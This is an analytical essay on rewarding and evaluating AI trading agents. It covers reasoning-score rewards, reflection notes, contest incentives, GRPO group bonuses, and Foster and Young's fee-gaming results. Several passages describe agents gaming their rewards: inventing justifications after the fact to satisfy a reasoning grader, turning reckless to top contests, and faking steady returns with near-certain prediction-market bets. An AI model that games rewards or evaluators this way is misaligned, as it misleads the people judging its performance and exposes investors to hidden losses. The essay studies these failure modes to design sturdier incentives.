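A developer could avoid much of the noise by scoring how an agent reached its decision. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick Chinese shares from daily news. They argue that a model rewarded only for returns memorises the shares that did well during training and invents reasons for buying them. They therefore had a second model score, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together. The evidence and reasoning don't include the later return, so it can't directly affect the score.

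If s is this score and r is the return above the market over the next ten days, the reward is

r × (0.5 + s) after a gain, and r × (2 − s) after a loss.

A gain of 4 points counts as 6 with perfect reasoning and as 2 with the worst. A loss of 4 points counts as 4 with perfect reasoning and as 8 with the worst. Sun and colleagues show that this reduces the influence of lucky, badly argued gains. But it also rewards risk whenever the reasoning score, s, is above 0.75. A perfectly argued trade that is equally likely to gain or lose 4 points has an average return of zero but an average reward of +1, and doubling the size of the possible gain and loss doubles that reward. Their alternative, r + 2s, where r is the return, doesn't have this flaw.

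Sun and colleagues report that the multiplying rule gave the most consistent reasoning and carried over best to US shares. The test lasted four months, or about eight separate ten-day periods, so its returns are weak evidence of skill.

Training on written reasoning may also change what the agent writes more than what it does. The second model reads the evidence, the argument and the final choice, but can't check whether the argument led to the choice. A trading agent rewarded for sound arguments could therefore learn to pick a share and then write a convincing case for it.

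Rewarding work that a program can check is safer. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes scoring intermediate products against stated inputs, without considering the surrounding narrative, and combining those scores with the outcome reward. For a trading agent, a check might confirm that it calculated a company's debt correctly from the accounts. The agent could still draw a foolish conclusion from correct calculations, so the reward must still depend partly on the outcome.

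### Learning from one's own trades

Agents can also learn without any change to the model, by keeping notes on their trades and reading them before the next decision. A policy gradient averages many small adjustments, but a note such as "stop buying bank shares" can reverse the agent's behaviour after a single loss.

Suppose an agent has two strategies, one that wins 55% of the time and one that wins 50%. It keeps a strategy after a win and switches after a loss. It will leave the better strategy after 45% of bets and the worse one after 50%, so it will use the better one only 0.50/0.95, or 52.6%, of the time. An agent that picked a strategy at random and never switched would do almost as well on average.

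In *ATLAS*, Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested a weekly review in which trading agents summarised their recent results. They ran seven models three times each over two months, using one stock for each of three market conditions. In the falling market, the average return was −5.8% without the review and −6.2% with it. The models that did best without the review tended to lose the most from it (correlation −0.78). Papadakis and colleagues conclude that reflection disrupts good strategies.

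Luck is a simpler explanation for much of that pattern. A model with a lucky baseline will probably do worse the next time, whatever its instructions. Given the reported spread between runs, a review with no effect would produce a correlation of about −0.4, and seven models are too few to distinguish that from −0.78. The results do suggest that the review didn't help.

Another method in the same study did much better. Every five days, a language model rewrote the trading agent's instructions, guided by a score of 50 plus 2.5 points for each percentage point of return. All seven models improved in the falling market, by 7.2 points on average. Yet if an agent's returns have a yearly standard deviation of 20%, luck moves each weekly score by about 7 points, while skill worth 5% a year adds a quarter of a point. Such a noisy score can hardly have helped the optimizer identify better instructions.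 The optimizer may have written general advice on limiting losses, which would help any agent holding a falling share. Giving the optimizer shuffled scores would show whether the feedback mattered.

In *RetailAgent* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly chose during the day whether to hold a share or stay out. Their timing was bad even after adjusting for how often they held it. When they could read their own earlier notes, they stuck to their choices for longer, and their timing got worse on days when they spent some time holding the share and some time out.

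### Contests that favour risk

Contests reward an agent for having the highest result, and a large gamble is often the best way to get it. Suppose nine careful agents each have an average return of 2% with a standard deviation of 3%, and a tenth, reckless agent has an average return of −2% with a standard deviation of 20%. If their results are independent and normally distributed, the reckless agent wins 34% of contests and each careful agent wins 7%. The reckless agent also comes last 49% of the time, but the contest doesn't penalize it for that.

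Selection from a larger group makes this worse. If an investor promotes the top 5% from a group of 900 careful agents and 100 reckless ones, about 31 of the 50 promoted agents will be reckless. The promoted agents' expected return in the next period is about −0.5%, compared with 1.6% for the whole group, so the investor would do better by choosing at random.

An agent that understands the rules has a reason to become reckless, especially when it is behind. Alpha Arena allowed very large positions, so a high ranking there could reflect recklessness as much as any view about prices.

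Group-relative training can also turn into a contest. Subtracting the group's average is safe only if each rollout's reward depends on that rollout alone. Some developers add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, so each rollout affects the others' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that in groups of K, the algorithm then weights a rollout's effect on the others by −1/(K − 1) instead of the correct +1. This trains the model to produce rollouts that score higher than the rest of the group, even by lowering the others' rewards.

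With two rollouts, the bonus for being different disappears completely, because both rollouts receive it and the subtraction cancels it. Gao and colleagues trained a model this way to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions. The model converged on the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. With the correct weight, the error fell to 0.08. Trading agents that train together in a simulated market could have the same problem, since each agent's orders change the prices the others pay.

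### Small gains and a rare disaster

A reckless agent's swings are visible in its record, but *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* notes that strategies with very rare, very large losses seem especially effective at making luck look like skill.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts at $100,000 apiece. Each pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens within the year, so the price is fair. He keeps all the money in government bills that earn 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund grows to $115.5 million, which beats the bills by more than 11 percentage points. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million.

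Oz has no skill, but he has a 59% chance of surviving five years and earning the same excellent return in each. At the common hedge-fund fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the excess return, he can expect to earn more than $19 million over that time.

A manager who fakes a smaller excess return is likely to survive longer. A fair gamble that multiplies the fund by 1 + a succeeds with probability at most 1/(1 + a), since otherwise it would have a positive average gain. A manager who fakes an excess return of a every year therefore survives T years with probability 1/(1 + a)ᵀ. The survival figures in the table come from Foster and Young, and the last column follows from the same formula.

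| Faked excess return per year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Years until the chance of survival falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% | 70 |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% | 23 |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 14 |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7 |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% | 4 |

Checking a fund daily doesn't expose a faking manager any sooner, because the manager can fake a tiny gain each day with the same overall chance of survival. Suppose 50 of 1,000 managers really earn an extra 3% a year and the other 950 fake it. After ten years, about 707 of the fakers still have perfect records, so 93% of the perfect records are fake.

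AI agents usually face much shorter tests. An agent that fakes 20% a year has a 96% chance of getting through three months. A prediction market already sells the unusual contracts it needs, so it doesn't have to find buyers for them. An agent could stake its whole account on a contract that costs 97 cents and has a 97% chance of paying $1, then do the same with the next one. After 20 such bets, it has a 54% chance of having won every time and gained 84%. The training example with the $150 loss shows how an algorithm could arrive at such a strategy without anyone intending it.

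### Why performance fees attract the unskilled

A typical performance fee gives the manager a share of any gain but none of the losses. If one fund gains $100 million and another loses $60 million, their investors are $40 million ahead before fees. At a 20% fee, the first manager collects $20 million, half the combined gain. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) found that, over 22 years, hedge funds also collected about 50% of investors' total gains in performance fees, although the average fee in their contracts was 20%.

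Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that changing the fee can't separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. If a skilled manager beats the benchmark by a fraction *a* each year for *T* years, an unskilled one can match that record with probability 1/(1 + *a*)ᵀ and collect the same fees. With a 3% excess return over ten years, the unskilled manager can expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's pay.

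We can test the usual remedies on a hypothetical $100 million fund whose benchmark earns nothing. A skilled manager who makes 3% a year grows the fund to $134.4 million over ten years and collects a 20% fee on the gain, or $6.9 million.

If investors defer the whole fee until the end, a copier whose fund crashes in year six no longer keeps five years of fees. But a copier still has a 74% chance of receiving $6.9 million, for an expected $5.1 million, and can't receive less than zero.

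*Clawbacks.* Taking back past bonuses after a crash has much the same effect. The manager loses what he was paid but nothing more.

Making the manager invest in the fund does little to discourage a copier who cares only about his average gain. His gambles are fair, so his own stake keeps its expected value while he earns fees on everyone else's money. He may also be able to cancel the risk by betting against his own fund elsewhere. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that restrictions on trading are essential because a manager can otherwise undo the incentives in the fee.

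Requiring a deposit that the manager loses if the fund crashes does not separate skilled managers from copiers. Suppose the deposit is $20 million in cash. The copier has a 74.4% chance of gaining $6.9 million and a 25.6% chance of losing $20 million, so on average he gains nothing. The skilled manager could have earned 34.4% on that $20 million by investing it herself. That is $6.9 million, the same as her fee, so she gains nothing either. A larger deposit would keep both of them out, and a smaller one would let both in.

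This last result depends on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that the copier doesn't mind risk, but most people would dislike a one-in-four chance of losing $20 million much more than giving up a certain profit of $6.9 million. The second is that the skilled manager can earn the same return on her own extra money. If her strategy works only for a limited sum, the deposit costs her less and can keep the copier out without deterring her.

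*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that deferral and clawbacks can't stop the gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies, because no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using returns alone. Anyone who saw Oz's 111 contracts would know that one event could wipe out the fund. Real portfolios are harder to read, and Foster and Young warn that it is very difficult to design a risk measure that managers can't evade with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices.

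Investors can inspect an AI agent more thoroughly than a human manager, if its developer allows it. They can log every order and run a copy of the agent through simulated crashes to see how much it would lose. But they will find only the dangers they think to simulate. An agent that had bet its account on an election result could go through a simulated stock-market crash without losing money.
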